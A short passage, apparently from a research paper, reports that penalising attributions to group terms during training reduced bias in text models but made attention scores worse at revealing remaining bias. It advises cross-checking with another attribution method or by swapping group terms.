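Penalising attributions to group terms during training reduced several kinds of bias, as it had in the convolutional network. Attention scores then became much worse at revealing the remaining bias, especially in models trained to give those terms low attention. Occlusion and most of the methods based on gradient size still revealed it. Developers who train against one attribution method should therefore check the result with another, or by swapping the group terms.
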